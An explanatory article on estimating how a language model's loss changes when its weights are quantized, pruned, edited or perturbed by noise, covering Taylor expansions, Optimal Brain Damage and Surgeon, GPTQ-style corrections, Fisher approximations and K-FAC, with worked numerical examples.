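# Predicting how a language model's loss changes when its weights are perturbed, without re-running the model

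## What does it mean to predict a loss change without running the changed model?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers (typically billions of them) set during training. Engineers also change the weights after training, for example to save memory or correct a fact. Each change makes the model somewhat better or worse at predicting text. The direct way to measure this effect is to run the changed model on a body of text and compare its results with the original model's. Some methods instead estimate the effect without running the changed model, using measurements of the original model or its weights alone. Most come from work on compression, where there are far more possible changes than anyone could test.

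### Loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one in ten, and zero if it was one. The average over a text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats. A loss change is the altered model's loss minus the original model's loss on the same text, so a positive change means the altered model predicts the text worse.

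Many papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among six tokens. Adding 0.01 nats to the loss multiplies the perplexity by about 1.01, whatever its starting value. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, has a perplexity of 5.607 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, which is a loss of 1.724 nats. Storing the weights in about 4 bits each instead of 16, using the paper's own rounding scheme, raised the perplexity to 6.015, a loss change of 0.070. An older format at 3.25 bits raised it to 7.683, a loss change of 0.315. The conversion matters when comparing papers, because a rise of 0.4 in perplexity is a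 7% increase for this model but barely more than 1% for one that starts at 30.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes up almost as often as the loss change, and some methods predict it instead. It measures how far the altered model's probabilities have moved from the original's, regardless of which token came next.

### How a transformer uses its weights

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as first turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, does further computation on the result, and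 adds its output back to the vector. This running total is called the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts it into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations.

Because every layer adds to the stream, the logits (leaving aside a rescaling step) are a sum of contributions from the starting vector, each attention layer and each MLP, all multiplied by the unembedding matrix. An error in one layer changes that layer's term in the sum. It also changes the terms from later blocks, because they take the altered stream as input. An estimate of the loss change from an error in block 3 therefore has to include how blocks 4, 5 and onward respond to it.

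### What changes the weights

Any alteration can be written as a weight perturbation, the difference between the new weights and the old.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to one of a few allowed values. With 3 bits there are eight values. If a group of weights runs from −0.07 to 0.07, evenly spaced values lie 0.02 apart, and a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.03, a perturbation of −0.003. Pruning sets weights to zero, so the perturbation is the weight with its sign reversed. Structured pruning zeroes whole attention heads, neurons or blocks at once, so the perturbation is large.

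An edit changes selected weights to alter one behaviour, such as the answer to a factual question, and should leave other behaviour unchanged. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient Training?* (2026) intervenes on weights directly and checks for side effects using the KL divergence on 50 factual prompts and the loss on 32 unrelated technical sentences. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new material, changes many weights by small amounts, and the resulting perturbation may not suit other versions of the model. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), an experiment on models of chess games took the weight change from further training at one point in a model's history and added it to the same model at other points. The loss on ordinary games rose by 0.16 to 0.26 nats for changes taken from later points, and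 by 0.32 to 0.44 nats for a change taken early on.

Hardware can also perturb weights. Analog in-memory chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as a conductance, that never exactly matches the intended value and drifts over time. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models this by multiplying each weight by one plus a random number, drawn once per chip and then held fixed. For a model with 45 million weights that predicts text from left to right, running the matrix multiplications on real chips raised the loss from 3.412 to 3.451. Unlike the other perturbations, nobody knows this one in advance, so one can predict only its average effect or a range.

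### Why not just measure it?

For a single perturbation, it is usually best to run the changed model and measure its loss. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2025) found in *EvoPress* that about 64,000 tokens of text are enough to judge a compressed version of an eight-billion-weight model, and processing that many takes seconds on a modern graphics processor (GPU).

Testing every way of assigning bit widths to a model's layers would take far too long. A model with 32 layers and a choice of 2, 3 or 4 bits for each has 3³² configurations, about 1.85 × 10¹⁵, and trying them all at one evaluation per second would take some 59 million years. Real searches involve even more configurations, because each block contains several weight matrices and engineers would like to choose a bit width for each matrix separately. Llama 2 7B has 224 of these matrices, and *AMQ* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2025)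 puts the number of configurations at about 10¹⁰⁶. Even with only two bit widths, *SFMP* (2026) counts 2²²⁴ configurations for an 8B model and 2⁵⁶⁰ for a 70B model. Converting the model also takes time. Lee and colleagues report that one widely used rounding method needs about an hour and a half to convert a 70B model, before anybody can test the result.

When the groups of weights being changed are smaller, even testing changes one at a time becomes impractical. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divides the matrices of a nine-billion-weight model into roughly 2.2 million tiles of 64 by 64 weights. A greedy search tests every tile, gives more bits to the best one and repeats, so the number of evaluations it needs grows with the square of the number of tiles.

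Still, a good search can need few measurements. Sieberling and colleagues removed twelve blocks from Llama-3-8B in adjacent pairs, and found the best of the 8,008 possible combinations by testing them all. Their evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the best candidate so far, found the same combination after 56 evaluations. On larger problems, the search takes a few hours on one consumer GPU. So an estimate is worth its errors only if it takes much less compute than running the changed model, or covers changes that nobody has built yet.

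### Slope and curvature

Most estimates start from the slope and curvature of the loss. On a plot of the loss against one weight, with all the others held fixed, the slope at the weight's current value is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and the curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. Training tends to leave a weight near the bottom of a dip in this curve, where the slope is close to zero and moving the weight in either direction raises the loss. The effect of a small change there depends mostly on the curvature, so a rounding error of 0.003 may noticeably raise the loss in a narrow dip, where the curvature is high, but have no detectable effect in a wide one.

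For the whole model, the gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight. The curvatures go in the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal holds the curvatures of the one-weight plots, and each other entry gives the change in slope along one weight when another weight moves. The gradient takes little compute to get, since training produces it at every step. The full Hessian of an eight-billion-weight model would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it. The gradient and Hessian describe the loss only at the original weights, so a Taylor expansion that uses them to estimate the loss assumes that the curve keeps roughly the same shape over the whole perturbation.

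### Three meanings of "without re-evaluating"

Papers that promise a prediction before deployment, or without data, can mean quite different procedures.

Some methods run the original model once over a small sample of text, called the calibration data, and reuse what they record. In *Predicting Quantization Price for Selecting PTQ Configurations Before Deployment*, Qiu, Mu and colleagues (2026) record how each layer's inputs vary together and how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to errors in that layer's output. They combine these with the weight errors from a proposed rounding to get its "price", an estimate of the KL divergence it would cause, without running the rounded model. Such methods still require a pass over the calibration data, usually backward as well as forward. They also require rounding each layer in each candidate format to measure the errors, unless one assumes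 a typical error for the bit width. The scores may also fit the calibration sample better than they fit other text.

Other methods run only a few changed models and extrapolate to the rest. Malinovskii and colleagues add random noise to one layer at a time, at 15 strengths, and record the rise in perplexity. They use these measurements to fit one coefficient per layer, which relates the relative error in that layer to the rise in perplexity. They then predict the rise for any configuration by summing the layers' contributions, assuming that the effects of separate errors add. For a model with 224 matrices this takes 3,360 evaluations, but the same coefficients then work for every configuration, and a solver can pick the best one in seconds. Lee and colleagues instead measure a few hundred complete configurations, train a small predictor on them, and use it to score hundreds of thousands more.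 Because the search moves toward configurations unlike those it started with, they keep measuring the promising ones and retraining the predictor.

The strictest approach uses only the weights, with no text and no model runs. *Beyond Outliers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each layer by how many extreme values its matrices contain, since these stretch the range that rounding has to cover, and by how the matrices' strength spreads over different directions. This requires one matrix decomposition per component, but the score only ranks layers by fragility and doesn't predict the loss change in nats. Methods called "data-free" are not always this strict. Malinovskii and colleagues' data-free version of their method replaces real text with random tokens but still runs the perturbed models.

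### How to score an estimate

Researchers test an estimate by running some of the changed models and comparing the predicted loss changes with the true ones. Absolute error is the size of the gap between the two, in nats. Correlation measures how closely the predictions and true values fit a straight line. It is perfect for any rising line, even if every prediction is twice the true value. Rank correlation depends only on order. Spearman's version is the correlation between the two sets of ranks, while Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the predictions put in the right order minus the share they put in the wrong order.

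Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true loss changes and still be far too large or too small. Suppose perturbing each of three layers raises the loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 nats, and a method predicts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The linear and rank correlations are both perfect, but every prediction is ten times too large. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they took gradients from a partly quantized model. Their estimates ranked the layers correctly but tended to overstate the loss change. Such estimates are good enough for a greedy search, which only has to pick the next tile to upgrade, but are no use to someone who has to keep the loss change below 0.05 nats.

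Most papers report rank correlations such as Kendall's tau, which can be converted into the share of pairs ranked in the right order. *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) reports an average tau of 0.79 for its preferred score and 0.76 for an older one, measured against the rise in perplexity when a single layer is quantized to 8 bits. The two scores therefore rank about 89.5% and 88% of layer pairs correctly. The differences are much larger when a method is applied to new models. In *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, Kim and Kratsios (2026) rounded one block at a time to 4 bits and compared the measured loss changes with two scores based on the Hessian. Spearman correlations averaged 0.59 and 0.70 over seven models, but only 0.15 and 0.22 over three models held back for testing.

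It also matters which measured quantity a prediction is compared with, because the change in a model's output can be a poor substitute for the change in its loss. On Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, Kim and Kratsios ranked the blocks by how far rounding moved the output probabilities, using a KL-type measure. The correlation with the true loss changes was −0.45, so the blocks that moved the output most tended to raise the loss less. Rounding can move probability among wrong tokens without much reducing the probability of the right one, which changes the output but has little effect on the loss.

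Even a nearly perfect ranking does not guarantee a good choice. *PruneShift* (Ye and Zhang, 2026) proves this with an estimate that orders every candidate correctly except the best two, which it swaps. With 100 candidates, the Spearman correlation is 0.99999, yet the method picks the second-best candidate, which can be worse than the best by any amount. A limit on absolute error does limit how much worse the choice can be. If every estimate is within 0.01 nats of the true loss change, the candidate with the lowest estimate is at most 0.02 nats worse than the best.

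## How do the slope and curvature of the loss give an estimate?

For a single weight, the estimate comes from averaging the slope. Suppose the loss has slope g and curvature h at the weight's current value, and the weight moves by a small amount δ. If the curvature stays constant, the slope goes from g to g + hδ, so its average is g + ½hδ. Multiplying by δ gives the change in the loss, gδ + ½hδ².

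With many weights, δ becomes a list with one movement per weight, and the model travels in a straight line from its old weights to its new ones. The same argument, applied to the slope along that line, gives the second-order Taylor estimate:

loss change ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, H is the Hessian, and δ is the perturbation. The first-order term, gᵀδ, multiplies each weight's slope by that weight's movement and adds up the results. The second-order term, ½δᵀHδ, multiplies the movements of every pair of weights by the Hessian entry for that pair, adds up the results, and halves the total. Reversing the perturbation flips the sign of the first-order term but leaves the second-order term unchanged. The estimate's error is called the remainder, and it arises because the curvature changes between the original and perturbed weights.

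### An example with two weights

For example, a model with two weights might have a gradient of (0.02, −0.01) and a Hessian with 4 and 2 on its diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries. Rounding moves the first weight up by 0.1 and the second down by 0.1.

The first-order term is 0.02 × 0.1 + (−0.01) × (−0.1) = 0.003. For the second-order term, the first weight's curvature contributes 4 × 0.1² = 0.04 and the second's contributes 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. The off-diagonal entry appears twice in the Hessian, so it contributes 2 × 1 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.02. These contributions sum to 0.04, and the second-order term is half of that, 0.02. Adding the two terms gives an estimated loss change of 0.023 nats.

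Without the off-diagonal entries, the second-order term would be 0.03, which is 50% too high. Omitting them can also make the estimate too low. If both weights had moved up, the off-diagonal entries would have raised the second-order term to 0.04, while the diagonal alone would still have given 0.03.

### Why random noise needs only the diagonal

For random noise, such as an analog chip's, the useful quantity is the average loss change over many draws. Suppose each of the two weights moves by 0.1 up or down, independently and with equal probability. There are four cases:

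| Movement | First-order term | Second-order term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.003 | 0.02 | 0.023 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.003 | 0.02 | 0.017 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.041 |
| (−0.1, −0.1) | −0.001 | 0.04 | 0.039 |
| Average | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The first-order terms average to zero because the noise has zero mean. The off-diagonal terms also average to zero because the noise in different weights is independent. That leaves the squared movements, each of which averages σ², the variance of the noise. The expected loss change is therefore ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its diagonal entries. In this example, that is ½ × 0.01 × 6 = 0.03.

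Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MoPe*, used this formula in reverse, to estimate the trace from the rise in loss. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and used the average rise in loss on a passage as the estimate for that passage. They wanted to detect whether the passage had been in the training data, on the theory that the loss curves more sharply around text the model has trained on. They compared the estimate with a directly computed trace only on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For the language models, its accuracy depends on the remainder being negligible for noise of this size. The same derivation works for noise added elsewhere. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to noise on the logits, using the curvature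 of the loss with respect to them.

The cancellation depends on the errors being independent. Many rounding methods are designed to make errors offset one another, as in the first two rows of the table, and for those methods the trace formula overestimates the change in loss.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Pruning researchers were using the Taylor estimate decades before large language models existed. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla used it in *Optimal Brain Damage* to choose which weights to delete from a network that read handwritten zip codes. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring the error again would have been, in their words, "prohibitively laborious". The Hessian was also a problem, because the network's 2,578 adjustable weights gave it about 6.5 million entries.

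They assumed that training had reached a minimum, so the gradient was zero, and they ignored both the off-diagonal entries and the remainder. Deleting a weight of value w moves it by −w, which leaves a very short formula for the predicted rise in error:

saliency = ½ h w²

where h is the weight's entry on the Hessian's diagonal. A backward pass much like the one for the gradient computes all the diagonal entries at once. The formula replaced the common practice of deleting the smallest weights first, which goes wrong when a small weight has a high curvature. It also applies to noise proportional to each weight's size: if the noise has a standard deviation of 1% of the weight, the expected loss change is 0.01² times the sum of all the saliencies.

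Le Cun and colleagues checked the prediction by adding up the saliencies of the deleted weights and comparing the total with the measured error, which for this network was the mean squared error. The two agreed well until about 800 weights, or 30%, had been deleted. After that, the true error rose faster than predicted. They attributed the gap to the off-diagonal entries, which matter more as deletions accumulate, and to the higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are deleted.

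Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the full Hessian. They reported that it was far from diagonal in every problem they had tried. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also lets the remaining weights move to make up for the deleted one. It looks for the perturbation that sets weight q to zero with the smallest possible second-order term, and the solution is

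saliency = w² / (2 [H⁻¹]qq)

where w is the value of weight q and [H⁻¹]qq is its diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. The whole list of weights changes by −w / [H⁻¹]qq times column q of that inverse.

In the two-weight example, suppose the gradient is zero and the first weight is 0.2. Optimal Brain Damage predicts that deleting this weight and leaving the second unchanged will raise the loss by ½ × 4 × 0.2² = 0.08. The first diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian is 2/7, so Optimal Brain Surgeon predicts an increase of 0.07 if the second weight also rises by 0.1. Both figures are correct for a quadratic loss because they describe different perturbations.

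The formulas always pick the same weight to delete when there are only two, but they can disagree when there are more. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Across repeated runs from different starting points, only Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted the right weight every time. In the case they illustrate, Optimal Brain Damage and deleting the smallest weight both left networks that could not relearn the task. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) extended the method from squared error to general error measures.

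GPTQ, a widely used 2022 method for rounding language model weights, applies the same idea to quantization. It rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step. To reduce computation, it replaces the model's loss with the squared error in the layer's output, whose Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs. It still assumes that the gradient is zero.

### Is the gradient really zero?

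The first-order term has to be negligible for the perturbations in question, and pretraining alone does not ensure that. *VisionMX* (2026), a paper on compressing vision models, makes this point about pretraining in general.

Making the perturbation smaller doesn't make it safer to drop the first-order term either. *BARQ* (2026) bounds the error of an estimate that keeps only the second-order term and uses an approximate Hessian. The bound adds up the missing first-order term, the mismatch between the approximate and true Hessians, and the remainder. If the perturbation shrinks tenfold, these parts shrink by factors of 10, 100 and 1,000 respectively. The second-order term shrinks by a factor of 100, so relative to the estimate, the missing first-order term becomes ten times larger and the remainder ten times smaller. In the two-weight example, moving each weight by 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes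 the first-order term (0.0003) larger than the second-order term (0.0002).

The slope also depends on which texts the loss is measured on. Training pushes the average slope over the training texts toward zero, but the slopes for individual texts can stay large and cancel. If a weight's slope is 0.5 on one text and −0.5 on another, the average is zero, but moving the weight by 0.01 still changes the loss on each text by about 0.005 nats, up on one and down on the other. There is no reason for the slopes to cancel on a kind of text that was rare in training. Fine-tuning on new material follows the gradient of the loss on that material, so it could not start if that gradient were zero.

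In *RTAQ*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how large the cancelling terms are. They compress mixture-of-experts models, in which each block contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them per token. To decide how many bits each expert gets, they apply the Taylor estimate to the error in the block's output rather than to the weights. On their calibration set, the first-order terms added up to 2.4 times the second-order terms when signs were ignored, but averaged about zero when signs were included.

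They drop the first-order term for this reason. They estimate the sensitivities from as few as 16 documents of at most 2,048 tokens, and with so few, whatever is left of the average gradient is mostly sampling noise. Keeping the term would rank the experts partly by that noise. This is a good reason to drop it when predicting the average loss over text like the training data. For the loss on one particular document, however, the same measurement suggests that the first-order term will often be the larger part of the change, which is a reason to keep it.

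Sampling noise also affects the second-order term, even though squared gradients can't cancel. For one of their three models, Choi and colleagues split the calibration data in half and compared the expert rankings from the two halves. The ranking's reliability rose from 0.47 with 16 passages to 0.69 with 120, so they used 120 for that model.

The zero-gradient assumption holds exactly for the KL divergence from the original model. This divergence is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so it has a minimum there and its gradient is zero on any text. The same is true of the squared error between a layer's original and altered outputs. A second-order estimate of either quantity is therefore no less accurate without the gradient term. But it can't show whether the loss on a given text will go up or down, because that information is in the loss's first-order term.

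### When the weights have already moved

Even if the original weights are at an exact minimum, the gradient is zero only until the first change. GPTQ changes a matrix column by column, so after the first column it works from weights that have already changed. In *First-Order Error Matters*, Zheng, Qin and colleagues (2025) argued that the gradient at those weights is too large to ignore. In Llama3-8B at 3 bits, they found that GPTQ's adjustments averaged around 0.01, and that the extra adjustment needed to account for the gradient was about as large in some places.

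The FOEM method adds the first-order term to the Optimal Brain Surgeon calculation. Computing a new gradient after every column would take too long, so FOEM approximates it as the Hessian times the change in the weights from their original values. This still assumes that the gradient is zero at the original weights. When the approximation is substituted into the solution, the Hessian cancels out, and the correction moves each weight that hasn't been rounded yet part of the way back to its original value. A factor β, set to 0.1, controls how far.

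In the 2026 AAAI conference version, Zheng and colleagues calibrated on 128 passages of 2,048 tokens and averaged three runs. Llama3-8B has a perplexity of 6.13 on Wikipedia text before compression. At 3 bits, GPTQ raised it to 9.86 and FOEM to 8.32, which are loss increases of 0.48 and 0.31 nats. This was one of FOEM's larger gains over GPTQ. At 3 bits, FOEM's perplexity was 8.17 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 8.32 for GPTQ, and 5.36 on Llama3-70B, compared with 5.37. At 4 bits on Llama3-8B, both methods scored 6.54. The 2025 version, which used a different update rule, reported an 89.6% reduction in perplexity for Llama3-8B.

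Whether the first-order term explains the gain is less clear. The derivation calls for β = 1, but that setting gave a perplexity of 10.37, worse than GPTQ's. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to large gradients amplifying the approximation errors. The two-weight example suggests a more specific reason. After the first weight drops by 0.2 and the second rises by 0.1 to compensate, the slope along the second weight is 1 × (−0.2) + 2 × 0.1 = 0, so the second weight is already where the loss is lowest given the first weight's change. FOEM's correction counts only the movement of weights that have not yet been quantized, so it gives a slope of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. With β = 1, it would move the second weight back to where it started. A small β may help mainly by keeping the weights near their original values, which limits overfitting to the calibration text.

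Better evidence comes from methods that measure the gradient of the partly compressed model directly. *G2PTQ* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recomputes it by backpropagation before rounding each block, using the error in the whole block's output. For Qwen3-0.6B at 3 bits, adding this gradient lowered the KL divergence from 0.451 to 0.363, though the perplexity rose slightly, from 17.27 to 17.48. The size of the correction also had to be capped, because it divides the gradient by the curvature. In directions where the curvature is small, the correction becomes so large that the Taylor estimate may no longer hold. Without the cap, the full method produced a perplexity above 10¹².

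The effect is larger at 2 bits. In *Align, Then Correct*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) store a small correction matrix beside each rounded weight matrix. They first fit the corrections using only the second-order term, then measure the gradient of the corrected model on 8,192 tokens of Wikipedia text. In every layer of Qwen3-4B, the step computed from this gradient was larger than the existing correction, and in most layers it was more than ten times larger. Some of that size could be sampling noise, which dividing by a small curvature also magnifies, but noise alone would not improve the model on other text. After the gradient step, the corrections undid 84% of the increase in perplexity caused by rounding on C4, a held-out collection of web pages, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Song and colleagues attribute the largest share of the improvement to the gradient step.

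## How is the curvature of a model with billions of weights approximated?

A 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, a common size in models with seven or eight billion weights, contains 16.8 million weights. The part of the Hessian that covers this one matrix has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 1.1 petabytes at four bytes each. Computing the entries is also difficult. For a vision model with 22 million weights, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) estimates that assembling the full Hessian would take months of GPU time. Methods that use curvature at this scale either work without building the Hessian or replace it with a much smaller approximation.

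### One perturbation at a time

Ordinary training software can compute the second-order term for a single known perturbation, ½δᵀHδ, without forming the Hessian matrix H. It needs only Hδ, a vector with one entry per weight. The software first computes the dot product of the gradient and δ, which is a single number, gᵀδ. The gradient of that number with respect to the weights, with δ held fixed, is Hδ. Taking the dot product of Hδ with δ and halving it gives the second-order term, including every interaction between weights and between layers.

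A Hessian-vector product takes more compute than running the changed model. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) counts nine matrix multiplications per linear layer for the product, compared with three for a gradient. Running the model takes one. So for one perturbation on one text, measuring the loss directly takes about a ninth of the compute, and the measurement includes the remainder that the second-order approximation leaves out.

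A less demanding version computes the gradient at two points, slightly ahead of the original weights and slightly behind them along δ, and divides the difference by the distance between the points. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, used this version because it works when the weights are spread over many GPUs. With the exact version, according to *HessFormer* (2025), even one product for a model with 10 to 100 billion weights exceeds the memory of a single GPU. For a 32-billion-weight model and 64 passages of 1,024 tokens, Granziol and Juarev's version took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs. If the step is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, and if it is too small, rounding error obscures the difference between the gradients. On Pythia-160M, Granziol and Juarev saw a clear structure in the Hessian only with steps of length 10⁻⁴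 to 10⁻³.

A Hessian-vector product is still useful for diagnosing why an estimate failed, because it separates the second-order term from the remainder. It can also correct estimates of how the loss changes when activations, rather than weights, are perturbed. But someone comparing thousands of ways to round the weights needs a summary of the curvature that they can measure once and reuse.

### From the Hessian to the Fisher matrix

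The first replacement is the Gauss–Newton matrix. It comes from splitting the loss into two steps, from the weights to the logits and from the logits to the loss. At each position in the text, the Hessian is then

H = JᵀSJ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) Hₖ

Here J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each weight, and S is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. The model gives token k the probability pₖ, while yₖ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k with respect to the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps JᵀSJ and drops the sum Σₖ(pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ, which treats the logits as linear in the weights.

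To compute the Fisher matrix, one draws a next token from the model's own probabilities, computes the gradient of the loss as if that token had appeared in the text, and makes a table of the products of every pair of entries in the gradient. The Fisher matrix is the average of these tables over many draws. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves that the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are identical for losses including softmax cross-entropy, which language models use. This holds at any weights, trained or untrained, because S depends on the probabilities but not on which token came next.

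The accuracy of the replacement depends on the errors pₖ − yₖ. They are all zero if the model gives every correct token probability 1, which no model does on ordinary text. If the model's probabilities match how often each token follows each context, the errors average to zero in every context, and so does the dropped sum. A well-trained model should come close to this on text like its training data, but there is less reason to expect it on unfamiliar text.

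*A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) points out that the Hessian of the KL divergence from the original model is the Fisher matrix. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix therefore introduces no error for that divergence.

The second-order term in the predicted loss change is never negative when computed from the Fisher matrix, even in directions where the loss curves downward and the true Hessian would give a negative value. Granziol and Juarev found strongly negative curvatures in OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights, measured on Wikipedia passages of only 64 tokens. A perturbation along such a direction could lower the loss, and an estimate based on the Fisher matrix alone would not predict that decrease.

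### Observed tokens instead of sampled ones

Instead of drawing the next token from the model, many compression papers use the token that actually came next in the calibration text. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, though papers often call it simply the Fisher matrix. The two matrices can differ a lot. Suppose one logit decides between two tokens, A and B, and the model gives A a probability of 0.9. The curvature of the loss along that logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever token comes next. The slope is −0.1 if A comes next and 0.9 if B does, so the squared slope for the actual token is either 0.01 or 0.81. Averaged over tokens drawn from the model, the squared slope is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the curvature.

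Over real text, the average is 0.09 only if A follows 90% of the time. If A always follows, the empirical Fisher gives 0.01, nine times too low. If A follows 60% of the time, it gives 0.33, nearly four times too high.

Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, justify the empirical Fisher by assuming that pretrained models lie near a local optimum of the loss. That assumption isn't quite enough, because only the average gradient is zero at an optimum. Overconfidence in some contexts can offset underconfidence in others, and the squared gradients would then be wrong in both. Kunstner and colleagues argue that the conditions under which the empirical and true Fisher converge are unlikely to hold in practice. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) also judges the empirical version considerably less useful as a curvature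 matrix for training. Drawing the token from the model's predictions, as the true Fisher requires, adds almost no compute because the backward pass is the same. Both *A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework* and *Under the Influence* (2026), a comparison of methods for tracing predictions back to training data, do this.

The approximation can also have the wrong scale. The loss is an average over tokens, so its curvature comes from squaring each token's gradient and then averaging. Many programs instead average the gradient over a whole passage and then square it. If the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, this makes the result too small by a factor equal to the number of tokens, or 2,048 for a typical calibration passage. The error doesn't change the ranking of layers, but it makes a predicted loss change in nats useless. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored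 Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, warn that scaling factors like this one are easy to lose when code mixes the loss with the averaging.

### Keeping only the diagonal

The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, but keeping only its diagonal leaves one number per weight, or 16.8 million for the example layer. In the empirical Fisher, that number is the weight's average squared gradient. As in Optimal Brain Damage, the estimated loss change is half the sum, over all weights, of each weight's number times the square of its change.

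*SFMP* uses the diagonal to decide how many bits each part of a model gets. To avoid rounding the weights in every candidate format, it also replaces each squared error with an expected value. If rounding errors spread evenly over a step of width s, their average square is s²/12. With b bits the step is proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1), so the predicted loss change is proportional to

Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ / (2^bᵢ − 1)²

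where Fᵢᵢ is the diagonal entry for weight i and bᵢ its number of bits. Moving a weight from 2 to 3 bits divides its contribution by 49/9, or about 5.4. This treats the range of values that rounding must cover as the same for all weights, which is a strong assumption, but it reduces the whole allocation to sorting. In practice *SFMP* adds up the diagonal over tiles of 512 by 128 weights and gives more bits to the tiles with the largest totals.

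*SFMP* estimated the diagonal from about 1,000 passages of web text. Its allocation for a 70-billion-weight Llama model took 30 minutes, compared with 44 hours for the AMQ search of Lee and colleagues. At an average of 2.5 bits, Llama 3.1 8B's loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.80 nats with *SFMP*'s allocation and by 1.07 with AMQ's. At 4 bits the increases were nearly equal, at 0.106 and 0.109. These results test how well the sum ranks the tiles but not how accurately it predicts the size of the change in loss. The published formula also omits the factor of ½ that such a prediction would need.

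The diagonal of the true Hessian can also be estimated. Multiplying the Hessian by a vector of random signs, and then multiplying each entry of the result by the matching sign, gives the diagonal plus noise from the off-diagonal entries. The noise averages out over repeated draws. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) applied random Hessian-vector products to one attention matrix of OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta. A single product showed the main pattern that appeared after 5,000, with some added noise.

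### K-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the interactions between a layer's weights without storing each interaction individually. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced it in 2015 to speed up training.

A linear layer multiplies its input a by the weight matrix W to produce an output z = Wa. Let b be the gradient of the loss with respect to z at one token. Changing the weights by ΔW moves the output by ΔW a, so to first order it changes the loss by bᵀΔW a. Because the Fisher matrix is an average of gradients multiplied by themselves, its second-order term is half the average square of that number:

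½ E[(bᵀ ΔW a)²] = ½ E[tr(bbᵀ ΔW aaᵀ ΔWᵀ)]

E stands for the average over tokens, and tr for the trace. K-FAC now assumes that the inputs and the output gradients are statistically independent, so that one can average bbᵀ and aaᵀ separately. With A = E[aaᵀ], the second moment of the inputs, and G = E[bbᵀ], the second moment of the output gradients, the estimate becomes

loss change ≈ ½ tr(G ΔW A ΔWᵀ)

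For the example layer, A and G are both 4096 × 4096. Together they have 33.6 million entries, about eight million times fewer than the full block. Their Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, is as large as the full block, but there is no need to compute it explicitly. Once A and G are in memory, scoring another rounding of the layer takes a few matrix multiplications, without running any text through the model. The "price" of Qiu and colleagues combines the same two kinds of measurement.

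The derivation also leaves out products between different tokens, which appear in the exact formula because a transformer applies the same weight matrix to every token in a passage. It also ignores every interaction between layers, because K-FAC handles each layer separately.

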